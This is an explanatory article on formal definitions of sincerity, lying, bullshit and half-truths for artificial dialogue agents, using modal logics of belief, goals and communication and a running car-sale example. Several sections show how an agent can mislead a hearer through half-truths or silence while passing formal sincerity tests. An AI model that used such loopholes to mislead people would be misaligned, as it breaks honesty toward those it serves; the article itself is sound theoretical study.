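# Formal definitions of sincerity and trust between artificial dialogue agents

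## Beliefs, goals and messages in modal logic

A dialogue agent is a program that exchanges messages with people or other programs. The agents discussed here choose each message based on what they believe and what they aim to bring about. In *Speech Acts and Rationality* (1985), Cohen and Levesque pointed to numerous existing prototypes in which a speaker plans its utterances to further its goals and the hearer tries to infer those goals. Rao and Georgeff (1995) describe a wider family of programs built on belief, desire and intention. Beliefs represent the agent's information, desires represent its motivation, and intentions represent the results of its deliberation. Together they determine what the program does.

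A program that chooses its words for their effect on a hearer can choose words that mislead. Arcol, a language for messages between agents, forbade this by requiring every agent to make only sincere contributions, and it let each agent assume that all the others did the same. *A Formal Account of Dishonesty* (Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, 2014) quotes a critic who concluded that such a language cannot be used where sincerity is in doubt, which rules out electronic commerce and negotiation of any kind. An agent whose partners may be insincere needs some account of what insincerity is.

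In *Designing Artificial Reasoners for Communication*, Lorini (2024) argues that a program can comply with a rule against lying or deceiving only if its designers can state the rule in a formal language, which must be able to express belief and the bringing about of belief. As an example, he expresses the ban on deception as a ban on making someone believe something that one believes to be false. This ban may not cover a seller who keeps quiet about a bad battery, since the seller has perhaps not made the buyer believe anything. Formal definitions differ on whether sincerity forbids only creating false impressions or also concealing relevant facts.

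Nearly all of these definitions draw on two pieces of philosophy. The first is John Searle's sincerity rule, from the theory of speech acts, which treats utterances as actions. Under this rule, a speaker who asserts something commits himself to believing it. The second is Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975), which lists maxims that people normally follow in cooperative talk. Under the maxims of quality, a speaker should not say what he believes to be false or what he lacks adequate evidence for. Under the maxims of quantity, he should give as much information as the purposes of the exchange require and no more, though Grice had doubts about the "no more". Grice also let a speaker opt out openly, by saying that his lips are sealed. Of these rules, only the maxims of quantity apply to what a speaker leaves out as well as what he says.

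### Worlds and beliefs

Modal logic adds operators to propositional logic. The formula B_a φ means "agent a believes φ" and is interpreted using possible worlds, an approach Jaakko Hintikka worked out for knowledge and belief in 1962. A possible world is a way things could be, described in only as much detail as the problem requires.

Suppose that a is selling a car to b. Let p stand for "the battery is sound" and q for "the car was serviced last month". Two sentences allow four combinations, hence four worlds:

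- w1: p and q are both true
- w2: p is true, q is false
- w3: p is false, q is true
- w4: p and q are both false

An agent's accessibility relation links each world to the worlds that the agent considers possible there. B_a φ is true at a world if φ is true at every world that a's relation links it to. The seller, a, has inspected the car, so in each world a considers only that world possible and believes exactly what is true there. The buyer, b, has not inspected the car and considers w1, w2 and w4 possible at each of the four worlds. Since p is true at w1 and w2 but false at w4, b believes neither p nor ¬p, and it is likewise undecided on q. The only world that b rules out is w3, where the car has been serviced and the battery is bad, so b believes q → p, meaning that if the car was serviced, the battery is sound.

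The actual world is w3, so b's belief is false. The belief operator allows this because it indicates what an agent believes and implies nothing about whether the belief is true, as *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (2016) notes. The operator does constrain how an agent's beliefs relate to one another, through the four axioms of the system KD45. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) explains that axioms D, 4 and 5 each correspond to a condition on the accessibility relation.

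| Axiom | Formula | Plain reading | Condition on the relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | B_a φ ∧ B_a(φ → ψ) → B_a ψ | a believes what follows from its beliefs | none |
| D | ¬B_a(φ ∧ ¬φ) | a never believes a contradiction | serial: every world leads to at least one world |
| 4 | B_a φ → B_a B_a φ | if a believes φ, it believes that it does | transitive: if u leads to v and v to w, then u leads to w |
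| 5 | ¬B_a φ → B_a ¬B_a φ | if a does not believe φ, it believes that it does not | Euclidean: if u leads to v and to w, then v leads to w |

The buyer's relation meets all three conditions because, in every world b considers possible, b considers the same three worlds possible. So although b is wrong about the car, it correctly believes that it is undecided about the battery.

KD45 lacks the axiom B_a φ → φ, which would make every belief true. Cohen and Levesque define knowledge as true belief, so a knows φ when φ ∧ B_a φ holds. This definition is weak, since a belief that is true by luck counts as knowledge. The Stanford encyclopedia also presents a much stronger one, on which an agent knows φ only if its information rules out every possibility of error. But the weak definition is enough to distinguish wanting a hearer to believe something from wanting the hearer to know it, and Cohen and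 Levesque's definition of sincerity depends on that distinction.

Axiom K, combined with the usual rule that agents believe every theorem of the logic, makes the strong idealisation that agents believe all the consequences of their beliefs, however remote. This problem is called logical omniscience. Sakama and colleagues acknowledge it as a fundamental difficulty of possible-worlds semantics but do not pursue it further. Cohen and Levesque soften it by reading "a believes φ" to mean that φ follows from a's beliefs, whether or not a has ever drawn the conclusion. They also present their formalism as a specification of an agent, which the program itself need not use in its reasoning. In the car sale, if b comes to believe q and still believes q → p, then b must also believe p, whereas a human buyer might fail to make the inference or might wonder why the seller mentioned the service at all.

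### Goals, intentions and messages

The goal operator works the same way over a different set of worlds. G_a φ is true if φ is true at every world that a has chosen to aim at. Cohen and Levesque leave out an operator for wanting because desires can conflict, and they assume that an agent resolves the conflicts before settling on its goals. Their agents also do not adopt goals that they believe are impossible.

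"Goal" has a broader meaning here than in ordinary speech. Cohen and Levesque count whatever an agent believes inevitable among its goals, reasoning that the agent accepts what it cannot change. If a cannot repair the battery, the battery is bad in every world a can sensibly aim at, so G_a ¬p is true even though a would much prefer a good battery.

The other idealisation is that goals are also closed under consequence. If a aims at φ and believes that, whatever happens, ψ will hold whenever φ does, then a aims at ψ. A seller whose goal is to deliver the car tomorrow, and who is certain that delivery always costs money, therefore has the goal of spending money, though most people would call the expense a side-effect. This is more serious when the side-effect is a belief. A speaker who wants the hearer to accept a message, and is certain that the message will mislead, has misleading the hearer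 as a goal and cannot excuse it as a side-effect.

Other formalisms are more selective about what counts as an intention or a goal. *Intention is Choice with Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) defines intention so that an agent need not intend every side-effect it foresees. In *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, the goal operator itself is weaker, so an agent whose stated goal is p ∧ (p → q) does not have q as a goal if it already believes q. The choice of operator in a definition of sincerity will therefore affect which agents count as insincere.

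Several definitions replace the goal operator with an intention operator, I_a φ, read "a intends φ". It comes from BIC, a logic of belief, intention and communication that Sakama and colleagues use in their account of dishonesty. Intention in BIC obeys the same axioms as goals, K and D, so an agent intends all the logical consequences of what it intends, even though the word "intention" might suggest a more selective notion.

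The remaining operator is C_ab φ, "a communicates φ to b". It covers any means of informing, in words or otherwise, and Sakama and colleagues assume that b takes in the message at the moment a sends it. Communication obeys K and D as well. A speaker who communicates p ∧ q thus communicates p, and no speaker communicates p and ¬p together. Further axioms tie the three operators to one another:

- I_a φ → B_a I_a φ: a believes that it has the intentions it has.
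- C_ab φ → B_a C_ab φ: a believes that it is sending the messages it sends.
- C_ab φ → I_a C_ab φ: a intends to send them.

Agents in BIC make no slips of the tongue. BIC also doesn't describe the message's effect on b, so C_ab φ leaves open whether b believes φ afterwards. Sakama and colleagues remark that a logic of time or change would suit that question better.

### Attitudes about attitudes

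Because B_b φ is itself a formula, another operator can go in front of it. Three such nestings recur throughout the subject.

B_a B_b φ means "a believes that b believes φ". It is true at the current world if, at every world that a considers possible there, b considers possible only worlds where φ holds. A speaker needs beliefs of this form to predict what b will infer from a message.

The formula G_a B_b φ means that agent a's goal is for agent b to believe φ. To evaluate it, we go first to the worlds that a aims at, and from there to the worlds that b would consider possible. Most definitions of sincerity restrict formulas of this form.

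The formula B_b G_a B_b φ reads "b believes that a's goal is that b believe φ". It expresses what the hearer, b, believes about the intention of the speaker, a. Its truth value at w3 depends on a's goals in w1, w2 and w4, the worlds b considers possible there, and not on a's actual goals in w3.

Formulas can be nested much more deeply than this. In Cohen and Levesque's account, the effect of an imperative is that the hearer believes it is mutually believed that the speaker's goal is for the hearer to think that the speaker's goal is for the hearer to adopt the goal of doing the act. They argue that without the extra layers, "go jump in the lake" would count as a genuine request. In practical systems, added layers may soon bring little benefit. *Generating efficient belief models for task-oriented dialogues* treats nested beliefs as indispensable for agents that plan and recognise plans, but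 finds very deep nesting useful only for equally deep reasoning, such as recognising a plan to have a different plan recognised. It also notes that some dialogue simulators work well with a hard limit on nesting depth.

### The seller and the buyer

To give the seller a goal, the model needs two more worlds, g and h. In g, p is false and q is true, as in w3. In h, p and q are both true, as in w1. The new worlds differ from w3 and w1 in the buyer's beliefs, because b considers only h possible at both g and h. At w3, a aims at g.

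| World | p | q | a considers possible | b considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | true | true | w1 | w1, w2, w4 |
| w2 | true | false | w2 | w1, w2, w4 |
| w3 (actual) | false | true | w3 | w1, w2, w4 |
| w4 | false | false | w4 | w1, w2, w4 |
| g (a's aim at w3) | false | true | g | h |
| h | true | true | h | h |

The model needs h, even though w1 has the same facts about the car, because b is undecided at w1. If g led b to w1, then by transitivity it would also lead b to w4, where the battery is bad, and b would no longer believe p at g. A buyer who has made up its mind must also believe that it has, and only a world like h allows for that.

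*Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007), which restates and amends Cohen and Levesque's 1990 theory, requires that an agent choose only worlds it believes possible. At w3 the seller considers only w3 possible, so g appears to break this rule. But worlds in that theory are whole courses of events, and an agent that has a goal to achieve something chooses that it hold later and believes that it does not hold yet. The conflict disappears if g is read as a later stage of the course of events the seller believes it is in, when the car is as it was and the buyer has changed its mind.

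Three formulas can now be checked by hand at w3.

**B_a ¬p** means that the seller, a, believes the battery is not sound. The formula is true at w3 because the seller considers only w3 possible from there, and p is false at w3.

**B_a B_b(q → p)** means that a, the seller, believes that b, the buyer, believes "if q then p". The seller's relation leads from w3 only to w3, and the buyer's leads from there to w1, w2 and w4. The conditional holds at w1 because q and p are both true, and it holds trivially at w2 and w4 because q is false. The formula is therefore true at w3, which means the seller is aware of the buyer's mistaken rule of thumb.

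The formula G_a B_b p means that the seller, a, has the goal that the buyer, b, believes the battery is sound. It is true at w3 because the seller's goal relation leads from w3 to g, and the buyer's belief relation leads from g to h, where p is true.

Since p is false at g itself, a's goal includes both parts of ¬p ∧ B_b p, meaning that the battery is bad but the buyer believes it is sound. At g the buyer would even believe that it knows p, because p is true at h and b believes it there. The seller can achieve this goal without saying anything false. If it says only that the car was serviced last month, which it believes, and b accepts this, the only one of b's three open possibilities that remains is w1, where the battery is sound. Sakama and colleagues call such a message a half-truth.

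## Sincerity as a limit on what a speaker may want the hearer to believe

The seller's half-truth about the service does not break Searle's sincerity rule, because the seller believes what it says. To count this seller as insincere, a definition can restrict the beliefs a speaker aims to produce in the hearer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief and Assertion* considers such a view, on which a speaker is insincere if she intends her assertion to mislead the hearer about the facts. Its example is a speaker who reports that a blue Lincoln Continental was outside Mrs Jones's house last night. She may believe her report and still be insincere, if she intends the hearer to infer something false from it.

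Cohen and Levesque gave a formal definition along these lines in 1985. Agent a is sincere about φ if the following holds:

G_a B_b φ → G_a(φ ∧ B_b φ)

In words, if a's goal is that b believe φ, then a's goal is that b know φ, where knowledge means only true belief. The formula includes no message. It applies to one proposition at a time, so the same speaker can be sincere about the service and insincere about the battery.

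Cohen and Levesque attribute sincerity, helpfulness and expertise to cooperative agents. An agent counts as an expert on a matter if the other agent adopts its beliefs on that matter. Cohen and Levesque call their versions of all three properties simplistic, but expect refined versions to yield a formal account of the behaviour that Grice's maxims describe.

### From an imperative to a request

Other formal work on speech acts stipulated the conditions for a request, such as the hearer's being able to do what the speaker asks. Cohen and Levesque needed the definition of sincerity because they wanted to prove those conditions from general principles of rational action. A program could then respond properly to a request without first classifying the utterance as one.

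The proof depends on persistent goals. An agent can drop an ordinary goal at any time, but it keeps a persistent goal until it believes either that it has achieved the goal or that it cannot. It does not knowingly make the goal impossible, and it eventually acts on some plan that it believes will work. If the agent is also competent with respect to the goal, meaning that its beliefs about what its actions will achieve are correct, it will eventually either achieve the goal or conclude that it cannot. An incompetent agent might keep forming bad plans forever. Cohen and Levesque, in *Performatives in a Rationally Based Speech Act Theory*, later added that the agent must believe the goal is not yet achieved, and that it may also drop the goal if its reason for having the goal no longer holds.

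Suppose the seller, a, says "sign the contract" to the buyer, b, and both know that b is listening. The proof is then roughly as follows.

1. The utterance leads b to think it mutually believed that a's goal is for b to believe something about a, namely that a wants b to adopt the persistent goal of signing.
2. b also thinks it mutually believed that a is sincere about its own goals. If so, a's goal is that it really have the goal that it wants b to attribute to it. By another of Cohen and Levesque's principles, an agent whose goal is to have a certain goal already has it. So b concludes that a does want b to adopt the persistent goal of signing.
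3. Everyone is competent to perform their own acts, and no act is forever impossible, so a persistent goal of signing would end in b's signing. b concludes that a's goal is for b to sign eventually.
4. b is helpful, which means that it adopts as a persistent goal any act that it believes a wants from it, unless the act conflicts with b's own goals.
5. b eventually signs.

Cohen and Levesque identify the request with steps 2 and 3. They combine these steps into a lemma, so that a hearer can infer the speaker's goal directly from the utterance, provided the hearer takes the speaker's sincerity to be mutually believed.

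"Go jump in the lake" is also an imperative, so step 1 applies to it. Suppose both parties know that the lake is freezing. Cohen and Levesque assume that nobody aims at an objectionable state of affairs, so both parties believe that the speaker does not want the hearer in the water. The speaker therefore can't want the hearer to adopt the persistent goal of jumping in, since achieving that goal would put the hearer in the water. Under step 1, the speaker wants the hearer to believe that the speaker has a goal it does not have. This makes the speaker insincere, so step 2 fails and the hearer does not conclude that it has received a request. The result is the same if there is no lake, because a hearer won't adopt a goal it knows is unachievable, and a speaker who knows this won't aim for the hearer to adopt it.

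The proof doesn't establish what the speaker did mean, and Cohen and Levesque suggest that the tone of voice may matter more than the content. The proof also groups a rude idiom with attempts to deceive, although nobody expects the idiom to fool anyone. Galliers (1989), in *A theoretical framework for computer models of cooperative dialogue, acknowledging multi-agent conflict*, bases the distinction on the speaker's expectations. If the hearer recognises the speaker's apparent goal but thinks the speaker never expected it to succeed, the remark may be a joke or irony.

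### The revised definition

Cohen and Levesque (1988), in *Rational Interaction As The Basis For Communication*, derived requests again, this time from a formal account of intention. Galliers quotes the new definition of sincerity from a 1987 version of that work. In the notation used here, a is sincere to b about φ if, for every sequence of events e:

G_a(a does e, and then B_b φ) → G_a(a does e, and then φ ∧ B_b φ)

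The definition now explicitly includes the hearer, so agent a can be sincere to one agent and insincere to another about the same proposition. In 1985 Cohen and Levesque defined sincerity only "with respect to p", although their formula included the hearer.

The events make a bigger difference, because the 1985 formula does not specify when φ has to be true. The revised one requires φ to be true at the end of any sequence of a's actions that a chooses and that leaves b believing φ. A seller that knows the battery is bad and plans to replace it is sincere if it does so before telling the buyer that the battery is sound. If it tells the buyer first, it is insincere, because the buyer will believe something false until the battery is replaced. A seller is also insincere under the revised definition if it truthfully says that there is a spare wheel in the boot but plans to remove the wheel before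 delivery, because the sequence of telling and then removing ends with the buyer believing something that has become false.

The later account also weakened the hearer's assumption of sincerity, making it a default. In the 1985 account, the hearer had to believe that both parties mutually believed the speaker was sincere. In the later account, as Galliers describes it, an imperative works as long as neither party believes the speaker is insincere, neither believes that the other believes this, and so on through all the levels.

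### Three kinds of speaker

The 1985 formula is simpler than it looks. A goal that φ ∧ B_b φ is equivalent to a goal that φ together with a goal that B_b φ, because goals are closed under consequence. But the "if" part of the formula already supplies the goal that B_b φ. What remains is:

G_a B_b φ → G_a φ

A sincere speaker therefore wants the hearer to believe φ only if φ is true in every world the speaker aims at. Whether φ is true in all of these worlds depends on two of Cohen and Levesque's principles. Here □φ means "φ holds whatever happens". An agent a takes φ to be settled true if B_a □φ, and settled false if B_a □¬φ.

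- B_a □φ → G_a φ: agents accept what they think inevitable.
- G_a φ → ¬B_a □¬φ: agents do not aim at what they think impossible.

If a speaker thinks φ is settled true, then by the first principle φ is among its goals, so it is sincere about φ whether or not it wants the hearer to believe φ. This holds even if the speaker is mistaken, because φ occurs only inside the goal operator in Cohen and Levesque's definition. Galliers's objection that the definition asks too much by tying sincerity to truth in the real world, when only the speaker's belief should matter, therefore fails. A seller who wrongly thinks that the battery is sound, and that nothing will change this, aims only at worlds where it is sound, and so is sincere in telling the buyer that it is.

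By the second principle, a speaker who thinks φ is settled false cannot have φ as a goal, so it is insincere if it wants the hearer to believe φ. In the running example, the seller is insincere in this way about p, "the battery is sound". At w3, G_a B_b p is true but G_a p is false, because p is false at g, the world the seller aims at. The seller is insincere about p even if it never mentions the battery. It is sincere about q, "the car was serviced last month", because q is true at g. It is also insincere about q → p, the buyer's mistaken rule of thumb, because the buyer still believes it at g, where it is false.

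The remaining speaker has no settled view. Neither principle applies to it, so whether it is sincere depends on what it aims at. Suppose the seller has not checked the battery and considers both w1 and w3 possible, so the battery may be sound or bad. It hopes for a happy customer and aims only at h, where the battery is sound and the buyer believes so. Then G_a B_b p and G_a p are both true, and the seller is sincere even though it doesn't know whether the battery works. Another seller with the same evidence may say the same thing to the buyer but not care about the battery, and so aim at both g and h. G_a B_b p is still true, but G_a p is false because p fails at g, so this seller is insincere.

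Cohen and Levesque's informal definition is more lenient than their formula. As Galliers quotes it, a speaker is insincere if it wants the hearer to believe something that the speaker wants to be false. The indifferent seller does not want the battery to be bad, so it would not be insincere under this definition. The philosophical literature on bullshit also discusses speakers who do not care whether what they say is true.

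The broad meaning of "goal" causes a different problem. Suppose the seller tells the buyer plainly that the battery is bad, but is certain that the buyer will still believe it is sound, whatever anyone says. By the first principle, the buyer's false belief is then one of the seller's goals, because the seller thinks it is inevitable. The seller also thinks p is settled false, so it counts as insincere about p even though it told the truth about it. The revised definition has the same flaw, since its formula requires only that b believe φ *after* a's actions, not that b believe it because of them. Avoiding this flaw requires either a goal operator that excludes what the agent merely accepts, or a condition that a's action make the difference to b's belief.

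### What the hearer can infer

Suppose the buyer believes that the seller is sincere about p in the 1985 sense, B_b(G_a B_b p → G_a p), and that the seller wants it to believe p, B_b G_a B_b p. Axiom K then gives B_b G_a p, meaning that the buyer believes the seller is aiming at worlds where the battery is sound. The buyer can't conclude that the seller believes the battery is sound, B_b B_a p, because for all it knows the seller only hopes so. It can conclude at most that the seller does not believe p is settled as false.

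This gap matters because Cohen and Levesque's hearer learns φ from an expert by first believing that the expert believes φ, and their definition of sincerity does not guarantee that first belief. The gap would close if the buyer also knew that the seller had inspected the car and believed either that p is true or that p is false. The buyer could then rule out the second and infer that the seller believes p.

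The proof about requests avoids the difficulty because φ is a statement about the speaker's own goals. Wanting to have a goal amounts to having it, so the hearer can infer directly from the speaker's sincerity what the speaker wants. No similar principle holds for belief. An agent can have the goal of coming to believe, say through a test, that its battery is sound without believing it yet.

Cohen and Levesque treat statements differently in their paper on performatives. A speaker who sincerely utters a declarative sentence wants the hearer to know that the speaker believed the sentence was true just before uttering it. Agents in their theory remember what they believed, so a speaker who did not believe the sentence knows that it did not, and cannot aim for the hearer to know that it did. The definition therefore implies that a sincere speaker believed the sentence.

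### The belief form

The requirement can also be stated directly:

G_a B_b φ → B_a φ

A speaker is sincere in this sense if it believes everything it wants the hearer to believe. This fits Galliers's view that truthfulness should be judged against the speaker's beliefs, though she applies the idea to individual utterances and thinks it too strong to call an agent itself truthful. The hopeful seller no longer counts as sincere, because it does not believe p. The hearer can also infer the speaker's belief in a single step, since axiom K gives B_b B_a φ from B_b(G_a B_b φ → B_a φ) and B_b G_a B_b φ.

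The following table compares the two forms for four sellers. Each seller wants the buyer to believe that the battery is sound, and none can change the battery's state.

| What the seller has found | What it aims at | 1985 form | Belief form |
|---|---|---|---|
| The battery is sound | A sound battery | sincere | sincere |
| The battery is bad | A bad battery that the buyer thinks sound | insincere | insincere |
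| It has not checked | A sound battery | sincere | insincere |
| It has not checked | A sale, whatever the battery is like | insincere | insincere |

Every seller who is sincere in the belief form is also sincere in the 1985 form. This holds in general in Cohen and Levesque's later theory, which adds the principle that agents choose only among worlds compatible with their beliefs. That principle gives B_a φ → G_a φ and makes the belief form strictly stronger. Under the 1985 principles, the implication is guaranteed only for matters that the speaker thinks are settled. The seller who plans to remove the spare wheel believes that the wheel is there and so passes the belief form, even though it aims at worlds where the wheel is gone. The belief form must therefore treat time as carefully as Cohen and Levesque's own definition does.

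Pruss (2011), in *Sincerely Asserting What You Do Not Believe*, argues that sincerity doesn't require belief, and that someone can sincerely and truly assert "Q and I don't believe that Q". If he is right, the belief form is too strict even for some plain assertions. That strictness may still be worth having for a dialogue agent whose hearers need to infer its beliefs from its messages.

### Promises and self-fulfilling statements

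The drawback is greater when φ is about the future and depends on the speaker or the hearer. Suppose the seller says "the car will be at your house tomorrow". It wants the buyer to believe this and intends to deliver the car, but it doesn't quite believe the car will arrive because the road may flood. This seller is insincere under the belief form but sincere under the 1985 form, because the car arrives in every world the seller aims at.

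But the 1985 form is also too weak for promises. A man who borrows money and promises to repay it out of lottery winnings may aim only at worlds where he wins and repays. Since he does not think these worlds impossible, he too counts as sincere.

For promises, it may be better to keep the belief form and change φ. The seller can aim for the buyer to believe that the seller has a *persistent goal* of delivering the car. Cohen and Levesque's agents are always right about their own goals, so an honest seller believes it has this goal even when delivery is uncertain, and a seller without the goal does not believe it has one. The buyer then learns what the seller is committed to and has to judge for itself how likely delivery is.

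Self-fulfilling statements are harder to repair. Suppose the seller says "we'll meet at the garage at nine". If the buyer believes this, both will certainly go, but the seller doubts that the buyer will believe it. Before speaking, the seller therefore does not believe that they will meet, so it is insincere in the belief form. It is still sincere in the 1985 form, because it aims for the buyer to believe that they will meet and is certain that the belief will be true if the buyer has it. Since goals include their foreseen consequences, the seller also aims for them to meet.

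A condition of intermediate strength would allow this case and still exclude the hopeful seller:

G_a B_b φ → B_a □(B_b φ → φ)

It requires the speaker to believe that, whatever happens, the hearer will be right if it believes φ. The seller in the meeting example satisfies this, but the hopeful seller does not, because it thinks the buyer could come to trust a bad battery.

Under the weaker condition, however, the hearer can no longer simply infer that the speaker believes the statement. The buyer can infer that the seller thinks it *would* be right to believe in the meeting, but not that the seller already believes they will meet. Even if the buyer agrees that it would be right to believe in the meeting, it has no reason yet to believe in it, since staying at home and expecting no meeting would be just as consistent. The belief form avoids this problem only by prohibiting the statement.

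### Speakers who do not want the hearer to believe anything

The 1985 form and the belief form both begin with "if G_a B_b φ", meaning "if a has the goal that b believe φ". When a does not have this goal, both forms are trivially true, so a counts as sincere about φ whatever its other goals are.

Without its mistaken rule of thumb, the buyer considers all four worlds, w1 to w4, possible at each of them. The seller still knows that it is in w3, where the battery is bad, but now it aims at w3, where the buyer remains undecided. The seller has no goal that the buyer believe p and no goal that the buyer believe ¬p, so it is sincere about both. It is also sincere about every other proposition in the model. Because the buyer considers w3 possible, anything the buyer believes at w3 is true there, and the seller both believes it and aims at it.

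The formula G_a ¬B_b ¬p is also true at w3. The seller believes the battery is bad, and its goal is that the buyer not believe this. It can pursue that goal by staying silent without violating either form of sincerity.

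## Sincerity of a single message, lies and bullshit

The 1985 form and the belief form restrict goals, so they apply even to a seller who never speaks. Sakama and colleagues attach sincerity to the message instead. In their logic BIC, agent a sincerely communicates φ to b if

C_ab φ ∧ B_a φ

This is Searle's sincerity rule written as a formula: a sends the message and believes its content. The communication is also intentional if a intends b to believe it:

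C_ab φ ∧ B_a φ ∧ I_a B_b φ

A seller who reads out a standard battery warning, expecting the buyer to ignore it, meets the first condition but not the second. Neither condition depends on how the buyer reacts.

### Three kinds of message

The following table lists cases in which the speaker intends the hearer to believe the message but may not believe it itself. In each case, the seller says "the battery is sound".

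| Kind of message | Formula | What the seller has found |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional sincere communication | C_ab φ ∧ B_a φ ∧ I_a B_b φ | The battery is sound |
| Lie | C_ab φ ∧ B_a ¬φ ∧ I_a B_b φ | The battery is bad |
| Intentional bullshit | C_ab φ ∧ ¬B_a φ ∧ ¬B_a ¬φ ∧ I_a B_b φ | It has not checked |

The definition of lying comes from the philosopher J. E. Mahon and does not require the statement to be false. A seller who misreads the test meter, concludes that a good battery is bad, and tells the buyer it is sound has lied, although the buyer now has a true belief. The definition does require a statement, so a silent seller cannot be lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* explains that so-called lies of omission are not lies under this condition.

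The intention condition excludes jokes. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* gives the example of an estate agent who jokingly names an exorbitant price. Caminada's simpler 2009 definition, on which a liar only has to communicate something it believes to be false, would count this joke as a lie.

"Bullshit" is Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to how things are. In BIC, the speaker believes neither the statement nor its negation, and need not intend the hearer to believe the statement. Sakama and colleagues describe a financial consultant, paid by the hour, who recommends buying stocks without knowing whether this is the best strategy. He doesn't mind whether the client agrees, as long as the client thinks the advice rests on expertise. A salesperson on commission who praises an unfamiliar product does want the customer to agree,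 so this bullshit is intentional.

The formula captures ignorance better than indifference. The hopeful seller from the previous section has not checked the battery but aims only at worlds where it works. This seller counts as bullshitting despite caring a good deal about the battery. A seller who knows the battery is sound, but would have said so either way, counts as sincere. BIC also has no degrees of belief, so it puts a seller who is nearly certain about the battery in the same category as one who is guessing.

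### Why there are exactly three

Suppose a communicates φ and intends b to believe it, so that C_ab φ ∧ I_a B_b φ holds. The following proof shows that the message is of exactly one of the three kinds.

1. Either a believes φ or it does not. If it does, the message is an intentional sincere communication.
2. If a does not believe φ, then either it believes ¬φ or it does not. If it does, the message is a lie.
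3. If a believes neither φ nor ¬φ, the message is intentional bullshit.
4. No message is of two kinds. Bullshit requires a to have neither belief, which rules out the other two kinds. A message that was both sincere and a lie would require B_a φ and B_a ¬φ. By axiom K, a would then believe φ ∧ ¬φ, which axiom D forbids.

The proof needs axiom D because an agent with contradictory beliefs could lie and be sincere in the same message. The proof does not use the speaker's intention that the hearer believe the message, which is included only because it is part of the definition of lying. If the speaker communicates what it believes to be false but does not intend the hearer to believe it, the message is of a fourth kind, which includes jokes and metaphors.

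If we read the goal as an intention, the result also connects message sincerity to the belief form, G_a B_b φ → B_a φ. When a speaker intends the hearer to believe its message, the message is sincere exactly when the speaker satisfies the belief form for it. The two definitions differ when the speaker lacks this intention. The consultant does not aim for the client to believe his advice, so he satisfies the belief form even though his message is not sincere.

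Combining two messages can produce a message of a different kind. A speaker who makes one sincere statement and tells one lie, intending the hearer to believe both, also lies about the conjunction. Two bullshit statements can also form a lie together. Suppose the seller knows that a mechanic replaced either the battery or the alternator, but not both, and does not know which. If it says "the battery is new" and "the alternator is new", each statement is bullshit. But the seller has also communicated the conjunction, which it believes to be false, so if it wants the buyer to believe both statements, it is lying. Checking each statement separately would miss this lie.

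### "The battery is sound, and I do not believe that it is"

This sentence has the form φ ∧ ¬B_a φ, known as a Moore sentence after the philosopher G. E. Moore. It can be true, since a battery can be sound without the seller's believing it. But no BIC agent can communicate it sincerely:

1. To be sincere, a would have to believe the whole sentence: B_a(φ ∧ ¬B_a φ).
2. By axiom K, a would believe each half: B_a φ and B_a ¬B_a φ.
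3. By axiom 4, B_a φ gives B_a B_a φ, so a would believe that it believes φ.
4. By step 2, a would also believe that it does not believe φ. These two beliefs contradict each other, which axiom D forbids.

The seller can still send the message, but if it wants the hearer to believe the sentence, then by the previous theorem the message must be a lie or bullshit. It is a lie if the seller has a settled belief about the battery, because a seller who thinks the battery is bad believes the first half is false, and one who thinks it is sound believes the second half is false. An undecided seller believes the second half but has no view on the first, so the message is bullshit.

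Pruss would reject step 1, because he denies that sincerity requires belief. The theorem assumes that it does, so it does not refute him. The theorem also depends on axiom 4. If a person believed something without realising it, step 1 could hold without leading to the contradiction.

### What a liar wants the hearer to believe

Mahon himself gives an example that causes trouble for the definition of lying in the table. An FBI agent is working undercover in a criminal organisation. The crime boss has found out, but the agent does not suspect this. The boss tells the agent that there are no informants in the organisation. He can't intend the agent to believe this, because the agent *is* an informant. He can only intend the agent to believe that the boss believes it. To cover such cases, Sakama and colleagues formalise a second kind of lie:

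C_ab φ ∧ B_a ¬φ ∧ I_a B_b B_a φ

Mahon's broader definition counts a believed-false statement as a lie if the speaker has either intention or both.

O'Neill (2003) required only the second intention, that the hearer think the speaker believes φ. His definition of a lie looks like Caminada's, C_ab φ ∧ B_a ¬φ, but his communication operator is stronger. In his logic, a communicates φ to b only if both share the belief that a intends b to think that a believes φ. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* criticises this definition for omitting the intent to deceive, because O'Neill's liar need not want the hearer to believe φ. The crime boss example is a good reason to reject that criticism, because the boss is trying to deceive the agent about his own beliefs, though not about the informants.

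Some liars have neither intention. Sakama and colleagues mention a woman who tells a telephone salesperson, falsely, that she has something on the stove. She needs the salesperson to believe that she can't talk now, but not that anything is on the stove. They cover such cases by defining a "lie with an objective", in which the speaker intends the hearer to believe some further statement ψ and thinks that the hearer believes φ → ψ.

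Much of the disagreement disappears if stating φ also communicates that the speaker believes φ, as speech act theory often assumes. The boss then communicates both that there are no informants and that he believes there are none. He knows the second claim is false and wants the agent to believe it, so he tells an ordinary lie about his own belief.

Under the same assumption, much bullshit counts as lying. By axiom 5, a speaker who does not believe φ believes that it does not believe φ. If it states φ in order to seem to believe it, it lies about its own belief, even if it has no idea whether φ is true. This may well describe the financial consultant. The assumption also explains why no BIC agent can bullshit about its own beliefs, since it always has a view on whether it believes something.

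The definition of message sincerity doesn't need to mention any of these intentions, because none of these liars believes the statement. In *On the Logic of Lying*, van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues also leave the speaker's intention out of their model, because they treat a lie as a change to the hearer's beliefs.

### Sincerity in a message standard

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, an association of companies and universities, published standards to let agents from different developers work together. Its standard library of message types includes "inform", which FIPA (2002) defines by a precondition and an intended effect. For a informing b that φ, they are:

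- Precondition: B_a φ ∧ ¬B_a(B_b φ ∨ B_b ¬φ ∨ U_b φ ∨ U_b ¬φ)
- Intended effect: B_b φ

The operator U_b φ means that b is uncertain about φ but thinks it more likely than ¬φ. So a must believe φ, and must not believe that b already has a view on it, even a tentative one. This doesn't oblige a to investigate what b thinks. If a believes that b leans towards φ, it should use a different act, "confirm". If it believes that b accepts or leans towards ¬φ, it should "disconfirm" ¬φ. Both acts also require a to believe φ.

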